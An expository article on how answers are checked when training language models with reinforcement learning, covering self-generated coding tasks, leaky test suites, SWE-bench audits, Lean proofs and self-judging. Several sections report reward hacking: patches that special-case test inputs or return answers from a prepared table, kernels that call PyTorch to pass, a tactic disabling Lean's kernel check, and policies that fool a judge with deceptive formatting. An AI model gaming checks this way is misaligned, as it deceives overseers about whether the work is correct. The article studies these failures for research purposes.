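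The check for a puzzle tests the answer against the question, as with a sudoku grid. A puzzle can still have an unintended solution. For example, if the puzzle requires a list in which every number is divisible by 7, the empty list passes. Haluptzok and colleagues therefore removed puzzles that could be solved with a trivial answer, such as a whole number from −10 to 100.

Their procedure began with 155 human-written puzzles. A model read a sample of them, wrote new ones and made 128 attempts at each. The interpreter ran every attempt with a one-second limit, and the researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle. They then trained models to imitate these solutions. This is fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, because the training doesn't use the wrong attempts. Later work applied reinforcement learning to the same setup, in which a model writes problems and attempts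 them, and an interpreter marks the attempts.

The largest model they trained was GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters. They measured its pass@100 on 228 human-written test puzzles:

| Training data | Pass@100 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Correct solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| One million of its own puzzles and checked solutions | 20.6% |
| One million puzzles and unchecked solutions by Codex | 21.5% |
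| One million puzzles and checked solutions by Codex | 38.2% |

GPT-Neo improved almost as much from training on its own checked solutions as from training on unchecked solutions by Codex, a far stronger model. Checking the Codex solutions raised the result by a further 17 points. Some of that gain may come from the choice of puzzles rather than the correctness of the solutions, because the check also removes every puzzle that Codex could not solve.

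Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the second improved results only modestly for the resources it required. They aimed for puzzles similar to the training puzzles, and their procedure did not make the puzzles harder as the model improved.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one language model both to propose tasks and to solve them. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to obtain the output. This output is correct by definition, even if the program has a bug, because the question is what the program does, not what it ought to do.

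The faulty program that sorts a list and takes the second item from the end can illustrate the three types of task. Given [5, 5, 4], it returns 5.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 5.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and finds an input that produces it. The verifier runs the program on the proposed input, so [5, 9] is as good an answer as [5, 5, 4].
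- In induction, the solver sees half of a set of input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that also has to reproduce the hidden pairs.

Deduction and abduction have exact checks, but induction has the same weakness as a test suite, because a wrong program can match every input-output pair in the set.

Before using a proposed task, the system runs the program to confirm that it produces an output, rejects it if it loads certain risky packages, and runs it again to check that the output stays the same. The second run is meant to exclude random programs, although one that returns the result of a coin flip would still pass half the time. The system stores valid tasks and shows the proposer a few of them as examples, and the proposer must write something different. Zhao and colleagues started the store with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

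The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the share of successful attempts at a task, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Among tasks that the solver manages at least once, the hardest earn the most: one success in eight attempts gives 0.875 and four give 0.5. But a very hard task will usually go unsolved and earn nothing. If the solver's true success rate is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's average reward is

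$$1 - (1-p)^n - p$$

With eight attempts, the formula's value peaks at 0.65 when the success rate is about 26%, and falls to 0.50 at a success rate of 50% and 0.07 at 1%. It therefore rewards the proposer most for tasks somewhat harder than those that produce the strongest GRPO update, and very little for tasks that are almost never solved.

A reward based only on the solver's success rate cannot distinguish a task the solver can learn from one it can only guess. Suppose a program scrambles its input beyond what the solver can follow and returns a number from 0 to 3. The solver guesses right a quarter of the time, so the proposer gets almost the maximum reward for a task that teaches the solver nothing. This loophole is hypothetical, but it could not be detected from the success rate alone.

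### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on ordinary programming and mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems from human-curated sources.

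Absolute Zero emphasises how well its training carried over to mathematics, where six models trained on existing coding problems had gained only 0.65 points on average. The comparison is uneven, because four of those six started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already scored 37.0% in mathematics and had less room to improve. The other two started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero gained far more, 15.2 points, but finished only 2.1 points above the instruction-tuned model. Some of its gain may therefore come from learning things that ordinary training also teaches, such as giving the answer in the expected form.

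Larger models gained more. The overall improvement was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-made mathematics problems.

Removing parts of the method from a general 7-billion-parameter model gives some idea of which ones mattered:

| Version | Overall average |
|---|---|
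| Full method | 46.8% |
| Proposer not trained | 45.4% |
| No earlier tasks as examples | 43.8% |
| No induction tasks | 43.8% |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3% |

Task variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to find the right difficulty. The evidence that this training helps is weak, because it accounts for 1.4 points, and one more correct answer on a single 30-question AIME paper raises the overall average by 0.28 points.

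Absolute Zero deals with the shortage of tests by changing the task. Predicting a program's outputs and finding its inputs are good practice in following code, but someone who asks for a program usually describes it in words and has no existing program to consult. Training a model to write programs from such descriptions still requires tests for each one.

### Training a model to write the tests

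Writing a test can be much easier than solving the problem. A model can write the test that expects 4 for [5, 5, 4] by working out one small case, without finding an algorithm. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. Their method, CURE, has the model write several programs and several tests for a problem, then runs every program on every test. The training data includes trusted tests, and a program earns more reward the more of them it passes. A program that passes all of the trusted tests counts as correct.

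A generated test should accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. If it accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects even one correct program, it loses a point for every wrong program it accepts. With three correct programs and five that sort without removing duplicates, the rewards are:

| Generated test | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Reward |
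|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] gives 2 | pass | pass | 0 |
| [5, 5, 4] gives 4 | pass | fail | +5 |
| [5, 5, 4] gives 5 | fail | pass | −5 |
| [5, 5, 4] gives 3 | fail | fail | 0 |

Wang and colleagues warn that paying a test merely for accepting correct programs would encourage trivial tests like the one in the first row.

They derived this reward from an analysis of how to choose between programs by counting the generated tests each one passes. Let $a$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $b$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $c$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. With enough tests, a correct program will almost certainly beat a wrong one if

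$$a(1-b) - (1-a)c > 0$$

Suppose 80% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass half of those and 10% of the incorrect ones. A correct program, which passes only the correct tests, then passes 80% of all the tests and a wrong one passes 42%, so counting passed tests favors the correct program. The count can fail when the model misreads the problem and writes both its programs and its tests accordingly. If only 40% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass half of those and 60% of the incorrect ones, a correct program passes 40% of all the tests and a wrong one passes 56%. Adding more such tests makes the wrong program more likely to be chosen. A shared misreading seems especially likely when the same model writes both the programs and the tests.

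CURE guards against this with trusted tests, which it needs for each of its 4,500 training problems, though it doesn't need reference programs. Training improved the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models' accuracy by 5.3% with one attempt, and by 9.0% with the best of 16 programs, chosen using generated tests. Wang and colleagues also used the trained tester to reward other models during reinforcement learning, and report gains competitive with those from trusted tests. This is closer to what a self-made curriculum needs, although the tester first learned from problems with tests supplied by people.

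*Code-A1* (2026) trains a code model and a separate test model against each other. This kind of training needs an independent check on the tests, because a test model rewarded whenever a program fails could earn that reward by writing incorrect expected outputs.

### How many wrong programs get through

Human-written tests are not a reliable standard either. One HumanEval problem asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not keep items in order. The program passed the original tests because the sets happened to come out in the right order on those inputs. With [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returns 8, 1, 6.

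Liu and colleagues tested 26 language models on a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests as the original. The largest drop in pass rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the expanded set.

MBPP has similar gaps. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small, untrained Qwen coding model and found that 15.3% of those that passed MBPP's own tests failed the EvalPlus project's extra ones. The extra tests have faults too, so failing one does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang later examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during training and failed the extra tests, and estimated that 47.6% were wrong, with a margin of error from 36% to 61%. The others had failed because of faulty expected outputs, invalid inputs,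 differences in convention or time limits. The estimate had started at 68.8% and fell as the audit identified more faults in the tests.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang's main experiment measured how these gaps affect training. He registered the main comparison in advance, along with the size of loss that would count as harmful. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same 250 MBPP problems under two conditions. It was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, in the leaky condition and the extra tests, about 105 per problem, in the strict condition. Each condition had five runs of 400 GRPO steps with eight attempts per group. Zhang then used the extra tests to evaluate the resulting models on 292 new problems from MBPP and HumanEval.

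Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher in the leaky condition, largely because its tests were easier to pass. On the new problems, the strictly trained models scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The whole interval lies below Zhang's preset limit of 1.5 points for an acceptable loss.

The damage is small partly because correct programs are still rewarded when a false positive is accepted. When both occur in a group, they get the same advantage, as in the example with two tests, and the update still favours correct programs over obvious failures. The update pushes toward only wrong code when every accepted attempt is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt.

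The wrong programs also had little in common that the policy could learn and reuse. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 of the really wrong programs were different from one another, and a search for deliberate tricks found none. A program that fails to handle duplicates earns a reward only where the tests contain no duplicates, unlike copying an integral back as the answer, which earns one on every problem. Accordingly, false positives made up about 15% of rewarded attempts both early and late in training. Untrained models had already made the characteristic mistakes on most of the badly affected problems, so Zhang suggests, in an explanation he labels exploratory, that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

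Both conditions also improved only slightly on the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. A loss of 1.5 points would have counted as acceptable, though it is more than half of that improvement. The experiment therefore gives little reassurance about training runs that produce large gains, where a leaky test suite could do more damage. False positives did not increase over 800 steps of training for a DeepSeek coding model of similar size, but the same test with a small Llama model was too imprecise to rule out an increase.

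The leaks were concentrated in a minority of problems, and Zhang could find most of them before training. He took 16 samples per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. On the 77 training problems with any such failures, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of all the false positives. This audit takes little compute, but it works only because someone had already built a second, larger suite for every problem. A model that invents its own programming problems would also have to write that second suite.

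## When each check is expensive: software repositories and formal proofs

A computer can test a short programming exercise in a fraction of a second, but the test suite of a large software project can take minutes. Suppose each training step covers 128 problems with eight attempts at each, so the verifier runs 1,024 checks. Those checks take less than two minutes of processor time at 0.1 seconds each, but about 85 hours at five minutes each.

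The cost of finding a correct attempt also depends on how often the policy succeeds:

| Success rate | Checks per success | Processor time at 0.1 seconds per check | Processor time at 5 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 10 | 1 second | 50 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 10 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 seconds | 83 hours |

Checks that take a lot of computation are therefore most wasteful at the difficult end of a curriculum, where the verifier spends nearly all its time confirming failures. LADDER could include some integrals its policy never solved because marking each failed attempt took so little computation. A training run on software projects has much less room for such problems.

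### Repairing a real project

The usual task is to fix a reported problem. On the website GitHub, a project keeps its code in a repository, users report problems as issues, and developers propose changes as pull requests. The policy receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix. It then works as an agent, running commands, reading files and editing code over many turns. Finally, it submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the code.

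The verifier applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other group passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so it catches patches that break something else.

A project runs only with suitable versions of its programming language and the packages it uses. Engineers therefore put it in a container, an isolated environment that holds the code and everything it needs. They usually do this with software called Docker. Each attempt gets a fresh container, so it starts from the same state as the others and cannot interfere with them. A step with 1,024 attempts needs at least 1,024 containers. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that starting and managing so many containers takes a great deal of memory, processing power and storage, and often destabilises the training system.

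Time limits reduce the computing time spent on each attempt. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system that trains without containers, allows each attempt 300 seconds of interaction and counts any command that runs for more than 60 seconds as a timeout. With such limits, a policy that has the right idea for a repair may still fail the task because the project is slow to build or test.

### Bugs that the model makes itself

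Real issues come at whatever difficulty they happen to have, and each needs tests that somebody has written. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a model create its own repair tasks instead. Their system starts with nothing but containers that hold real projects. One policy plays two roles, an injector that adds bugs and a solver that repairs them:

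1. The injector explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It selects tests that pass and writes a script to run them in less than 90 seconds.
2. It breaks the code by deleting parts of several files or by undoing old improvements recorded in the project's history.
3. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the damage.
4. The system runs the tests on the original code, on the broken code and with the weakened tests in place. This confirms that the bug makes passing tests fail and that the weakened tests hide some of those failures. The system then restores each changed file separately, and rejects the bug if restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass.
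5. The solver receives the broken code and the missing tests, but no description of the bug in words. After it submits a patch, the system puts the original test files back and runs them. The reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

The system also erases the project's version history before the solver starts, because the solver could otherwise look up the original code.

This arrangement avoids the main difficulty with self-made programming problems, which is finding trustworthy expected outputs. The original code already passes the project's tests, so it serves as the reference solution for every bug. But each bug needs many test runs. A bug that spans five files takes three runs to validate, five more to check the files separately, and another eight to test eight attempted repairs. At the 90-second limit, those 16 runs take 24 minutes, not counting the time the model spends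 reading and writing.

The injector's reward is similar to that of Absolute Zero's proposer. It is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and $1 - 1.8s$ for any other valid bug, where $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so with eight attempts the average reward again peaks at a success rate of about 26%.

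Adjusting the injector's reward to the solver's success rate worked only slightly better than giving the same reward for every valid bug. Wei and colleagues suggest that the injector can learn little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug easier or harder. Training the proposer had also made little difference in Absolute Zero.

The kind of bug mattered more. Without detailed instructions, the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and combining deletions with undoing past code changes worked best. The system also turns failed repairs into new tasks. If a solver restores four of five deleted functions, for example, the next attempt can start from code with only one missing. Wei and colleagues use these tasks to add variety. The tasks may also provide intermediate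 levels of difficulty, although some failed repairs leave the code worse than before.

### What the self-made bugs achieved

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter coding model that Meta had not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Training raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real issues. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on human-written issues and tests in the same containers. Both benchmarks describe bugs in words, but the self-made tasks gave the solver no such descriptions, so the skill carried over to a different form of the problem.

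It is less clear that self-made bugs are better training tasks than human-written issues. In another run, the model practised only on a stored collection of bugs from earlier self-play, and did worse than the model that kept inventing new ones. A steady supply of new tasks seems to help, and the model trained on human-written issues didn't have one. A run with a much larger stock of human-written issues would help show whether the advantage comes from that supply or from the self-made bugs themselves.

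The training ran for 150 steps, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens, on 512 Nvidia H100 processors. Of these, 448 produced attempts and 64 updated the model. This split shows how much of the hardware goes into producing attempts when each one involves many turns of work on a large project. It does not measure the computing needed for checking, because the 448 processors ran the model, not the test suites.

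Wei and colleagues also explain why the game between injector and solver may eventually stop teaching anything. The injector could exploit a loophole like the one in Absolute Zero's reward by adding code that makes the tests pass at random about a quarter of the time, then scrambling the project so that the solver cannot find the change. More simply, it could keep hiding the same kind of bug more deeply and never cover other skills. They recommend drawing on many real projects and keeping the injector close to its original instructions.

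*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher, a model that stays fixed during training and attempts the same bugs as the solver with the same limit on interactions. When the solver fails to fix a bug, the teacher's success shows that the bug can be solved. The *SWE-growth* injector also learns from examples based on tasks that the solver has recently failed. The teacher's attempts require additional containers and test runs.

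### Good repairs that fail

A project's tests can give the wrong mark even when they run correctly. In 2024, engineers screened SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks (16% of the full set).

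The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One task, from the Pylint project, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. A working repair that uses another name therefore fails at the import, before any test runs.

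In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour not described in the issue. One pull request for the mathematics package SymPy fixed three problems, but the task description includes only one. A policy can fix that one correctly and still fail the tests for the other two.

Such false negatives are a particular problem for a curriculum because they make a task look harder than it is. A designer who selects tasks that the policy rarely solves will also select tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, and then spend the most processor time on them.

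Tests can also reward memory instead of skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes in its reasoning. If the model recalled such a name in one of eight attempts and repaired the fault under different names in the other seven, GRPO would give the attempt with the recalled name an advantage of +2.65 and penalise the seven good repairs.

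OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers assigned this fault to 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents assigned it to 4.1%.

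OpenAI attributes these faults to open-source developers writing tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the issue does not record. Training sets that take their tests from pull requests can have the same faults.

### Bad repairs that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured the opposite error, in which tests accept a patch that doesn't solve the issue. Rajan asked a language model to write such patches, then ran each one that passed the tests and the developers' own fix on the same inputs. He counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on at least one input. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks were hackable. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote them, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

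The comparison with the developers' fix matters because a supposed hack can turn out to be the correct fix. That was the only reason three of the 14 tasks behind the 28.6% rate reported in Rajan's first version had passed. Gupta and Joshi cite a nearly identical figure from that version.

Neither of the newer rates measures how often a policy would cheat during training. The attacker set out to fool the tests and saw part of the real fix, which a policy would not. When Rajan hid the fix from Sonnet 5.5, its rate fell to 32.0%. Different behaviour also isn't always wrong, since a problem can have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, with the fix visible to both.

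Rajan therefore also examined patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. This agent learned by imitating successful attempts, but an attempt counted as successful if it passed the tests, much as it would in reinforcement learning. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the real fix on a case that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of the output. A language model judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong, and the same procedure gave 5.4% for a second training set, but no person checked these judgements.

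Some of the wrong patches contained deliberate tricks. One had separate code for the exact case in the test. Another recognised the random numbers that the test would generate and returned answers from a prepared table. Zhang had searched for such tricks in the worst-affected of his short exercises and found none. An agent that can explore a whole project may have more ways to discover what the tests check.

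### Repairing the tests

A designer can ask a language model to write extra tests that catch wrong patches, but those tests need checking as well. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the model-written tests that ran to a clear result rejected the developers' own fix, so using them as a reward would penalise correct repairs. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

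Running each new test on the real fix removes these errors, but it does not show that the test catches the wrong patch. Rajan first used a language model to judge this. In the run that skipped the check on the real fix, the model classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A useful test must pass on the real fix and fail on the wrong patch, and a computer can check both. Rajan later kept only tests that met both conditions, which produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches from one training set.

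Larger repairs need people. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the original benchmark's flagged tasks, leaving 642 tasks in the cleaned set. According to Rajan, they repaired or removed 480 tasks, so the work took about 50 minutes per task. Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to make a program reject untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two that appeared in the tests.

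### GPU kernels

In some tasks, a model can produce the right output without doing the intended work. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. To get faster kernels, developers can train a model to write them in a language called Triton and compare the results with those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The model can pass this comparison by calling PyTorch's own matrix multiplication and adding a Triton kernel that merely copies data. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules and a language-model judge to check that the kernel does the calculation itself. With this check, the share of tasks that AutoTriton, an earlier model, solved within ten attempts fell from 87% to 57% on single operations and from 94% to 1% on tasks that combine several operations. Woo and colleagues trained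 a model with the check, and its score fell only from 81% to 78% on single operations. On combined operations it fell from 77% to 23%, so the training had not removed the shortcut there. This model had practised only on single operations, but a model trained only on combined ones did worse on combined tasks, at 16%, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much.

### What Lean's kernel guarantees

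Formal proofs avoid a weakness of test suites, which check only the inputs they contain. A proof that all even numbers have some property covers every even number. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check.

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that carry out part of the argument automatically. A tactic can be long and complicated, and may contain bugs. But its output has to be a complete chain of elementary logical steps, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic therefore cannot make Lean accept a false theorem unless the kernel is faulty too. (This kernel has nothing to do with GPU kernels.)

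Lean can mark a proof of any statement once somebody has written the statement down, so nobody needs to know a proof in advance or prepare tests. Formal theorems share this advantage with integrals, which makes them well suited to a curriculum of new problems that a model writes itself.

The verifier that runs Lean must still use the kernel properly. Lean lets a user leave a gap in a proof with `sorry` or assume a new axiom, so the verifier must reject proofs that depend on either. It must also check that the policy proved the original statement and not a convenient variation. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Rajan found a task whose grader accepted a Lean proof after a custom tactic had switched off the kernel's check.

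Checking a finished proof is often quick, but searching for one can take a lot of computation because the policy may try many steps, and Lean has to check each one. An attempt with 1,000 checks at 0.1 seconds each would take 100 seconds of processor time. As with software tests, problems that the policy rarely solves take the most computation, since a failed search usually continues until it reaches its limit.

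### AlphaProof's practice problems

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in Nature in 2025, learns to prove theorems in Lean through reinforcement learning. A language model proposes the next tactic, Lean applies it and returns whatever remains to be proved, and a search procedure selects which unfinished proofs to continue. The model then trains on the successful proofs.

Mathematicians have written far too few formal problems for this kind of training. DeepMind therefore used another language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, which produced millions of statements of varying difficulty. If the model changes a condition by mistake, the result is a different problem, but proving it still exercises the same skills. AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, so it can learn from many translations that turn out to be false.

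For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training on variants of the problem it has to solve, as in LADDER's test-time reinforcement learning, but with millions of variants per problem instead of about 800. For a theorem about $n$ numbers, a variant might ask for the case of two numbers, add a helpful assumption or state a partial result. The kernel can mark proofs of all these variants.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. It took up to three days on a problem, while the students had nine hours over two sessions for the whole contest. A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why this method needs so much computation. If a system made one 100-second attempt at each of a million variants, the Lean checks alone would take about 28,000 hours of processor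 time, or a little more than a day on 1,000 processors. AlphaProof also needs processors to run and train its model.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement matches the intended problem. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof did not have to rely on automatic translations of them.

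One kind of translation error makes a problem trivial. Suppose the task is to show that if two positive real numbers add up to 1, their product is at most 1/4. If the translation uses positive whole numbers instead, no pair satisfies the condition, because two positive whole numbers add up to at least 2. Any conclusion follows logically from a condition that nothing can meet, so a policy can prove the statement by pointing out the contradiction, without reasoning about products. This false positive is exploitable because the policy could learn to look for contradictory conditions in every problem.

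Other errors make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, $a - b + b = a$ for any two numbers. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and $3 - 5 + 5$ gives 5. A policy that has to prove the rule for all natural numbers will never succeed, and every attempt will use up its full search budget.

Such faults are common even in published benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) that lists 4,833 findings in five Lean benchmarks, including 398 with mechanical proofs. The findings include statements with no real content and loopholes in the programs that run Lean, which raise a model's score, and unprovable statements, which lower it.

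Translation matters even more when Lean has to confirm an answer to an ordinary mathematics question. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that turns each answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5% are correct. For the rest, Lean's kernel checks the proof correctly, but the proved statement doesn't answer the original question.

Searching for proofs of both a translated statement and its negation can expose some false translations. Trying to derive a contradiction from the statement's conditions alone can expose some translations that are empty because their conditions can never all hold. Both tests take more computation, and neither can detect a translation that is true and interesting but different from the original.

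### Spending fewer checks

Choosing problems by their expected success rate saves the most processor time. At five minutes per check and eight attempts per group, getting a group with both passes and failures takes an average of about 40 minutes of processor time if the policy solves the problem half the time, and 8.6 hours if it solves it 1% of the time. But a strict filter removes the problems that the curriculum is supposed to reach, so it makes sense to retest a few discarded problems occasionally, despite the extra processor time.

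The verifier can also run its fastest tests first. For a software repair, it might start with the few tests aimed at the reported problem and run the full suite only if they pass. Suppose the quick tests take 10 seconds and catch 80% of wrong patches, while the full suite takes 300 seconds. At a success rate of 1%, the average check falls from 300 seconds to about 72. At 50%, it falls only to 190, because more patches reach the full suite. Running the quick tests first therefore saves the most time per check on hard problems, where saving time matters most.

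If the quick tests are part of the full suite and the reward requires every test to pass, running them first does not change any marks. It does rule out rewards based on the share of tests passed, because the verifier no longer runs every test on every attempt. Dropping the full suite altogether saves more time but lets more wrong patches through. Wei and colleagues' 90-second limit has a milder drawback, since it steers the injector away from parts of a project that only slow tests cover.

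Running checks in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total work. With 1,024 processors, the 85 hours of checks in a training step take five minutes. The processors that update the model would still be idle for those five minutes, so engineers often let training continue while other machines produce and mark attempts. The model may have changed several times by the time an attempt is ready, so the update uses an attempt from an older version, which makes the update less reliable.

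Wei and colleagues discard any attempt that is more than eight training steps old. If a step takes two minutes, an attempt that takes 20 minutes is ten steps old when it finishes, so it is discarded. Hard tasks probably take longer than easy ones, so the limit may remove them more often. A higher limit keeps more hard tasks, but the training data is older.

*SWE-World* removes test runs from the training loop. One language model predicts the feedback that the agent would get from running its code, and another predicts whether the finished patch is correct. Training then needs no containers, but because the reward is a prediction, the policy can learn to write patches that the second model overrates. Running the real tests on the patches this model accepts would catch many of these false positives, but it would require containers again and would not recover correct patches that the model had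 rejected.

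## When the model marks its own answers

Most tasks have no integrator, test suite or proof kernel to mark answers. In *SELF REWARDING SELF IMPROVING*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could mark them instead. Tufa Labs, the company behind LADDER, released the paper in May 2025 and revised it that August under the title RLSR. The first version covers a number puzzle, simple integrals and the MIT Integration Bee exam.

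The marking model, called the judge, reads the question and the policy's final answer and replies "correct" or "incorrect" without an answer key. Simonds and colleagues kept the judge's parameters fixed throughout training, so the way it marked answers could not change as the policy trained. They also showed it only the text inside the answer tags, so a persuasive explanation could not influence the verdict.

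Having a model mark its own answers relies on the generator-verifier gap, the idea that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. But the judge doesn't have to check an antiderivative by differentiating it, and can mark an answer correct because it looks right.

### Four prompts for one judge

The number puzzle was Countdown. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, for example, the policy can answer (7 × 3) − 2. A short program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the program's. They used Qwen 2.5 7B as both policy and judge, and tried four versions of the judge's instructions, from simple to very explicit.

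Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under all four versions of its instructions. Under three of them, the policy then learned to get wrong answers accepted through what Simonds and colleagues describe as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The judge's marks diverged from the true ones, and the policy did badly when a program marked its answers. Under the most explicit instructions, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers, and the policy improved by about 20% over the untrained model, roughly as much as a policy trained with the program's marks.

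This shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can mark Countdown well enough to train on. However, the researchers revised the prompt repeatedly to reduce false positives, which they needed the program to measure. All four prompts looked sound at the start. On a task that only a judge can mark, the reward would rise in every run, and it would be hard to tell which prompt had failed.

### One wrong mark in ten

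On a set of simple integrals with known solutions, the same model, acting as judge, accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. Its accuracy as a solver still rose on both the training and the test problems. Some of the "wrong" answers it accepted were probably right, because the researchers measured errors with a SymPy-based check that fails a correct antiderivative written in the wrong notation, even though the judge could read it.

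An error rate of 10% in the judge is fairly harmless on problems of this difficulty. The untrained model solved 54% of them, leaving format errors aside. Out of 100 attempts, the judge would then accept about 49 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 91% of the rewards would go to right answers. If the model solved only 10% of the problems, half of the rewards would go to wrong answers, and if it solved 1%, about 92% would.

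Groups in which every attempt is wrong did little harm in LADDER, but they can do damage here. If a judge accepts each wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, it has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of eight, and GRPO then reinforces any attempt it accepts. Over many problems, these updates partly cancel out if the accepted answers have nothing in common, but add up if they share a feature that the policy can reproduce.

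The judge's false positive rate also rose gradually during training. One likely reason is that the policy stops making obvious mistakes as it improves, and the judge tends to miss the ones that remain.

### The MIT exam without an integrator

For the MIT exam, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 9,000 variants in LADDER's style, attempted them and marked its own attempts. Its score rose by 8 percentage points to 43%. The researchers marked the final answers by hand and accepted correct ones in faulty notation, so this gain is less likely than the Llama result in LADDER to come from better syntax. But 8 points on a 20-question exam is fewer than two questions. GPT-4o scored 42%, so the paper's claim to have surpassed it is based on a difference of a fifth of a question. The score then levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the limits of the fixed judge.

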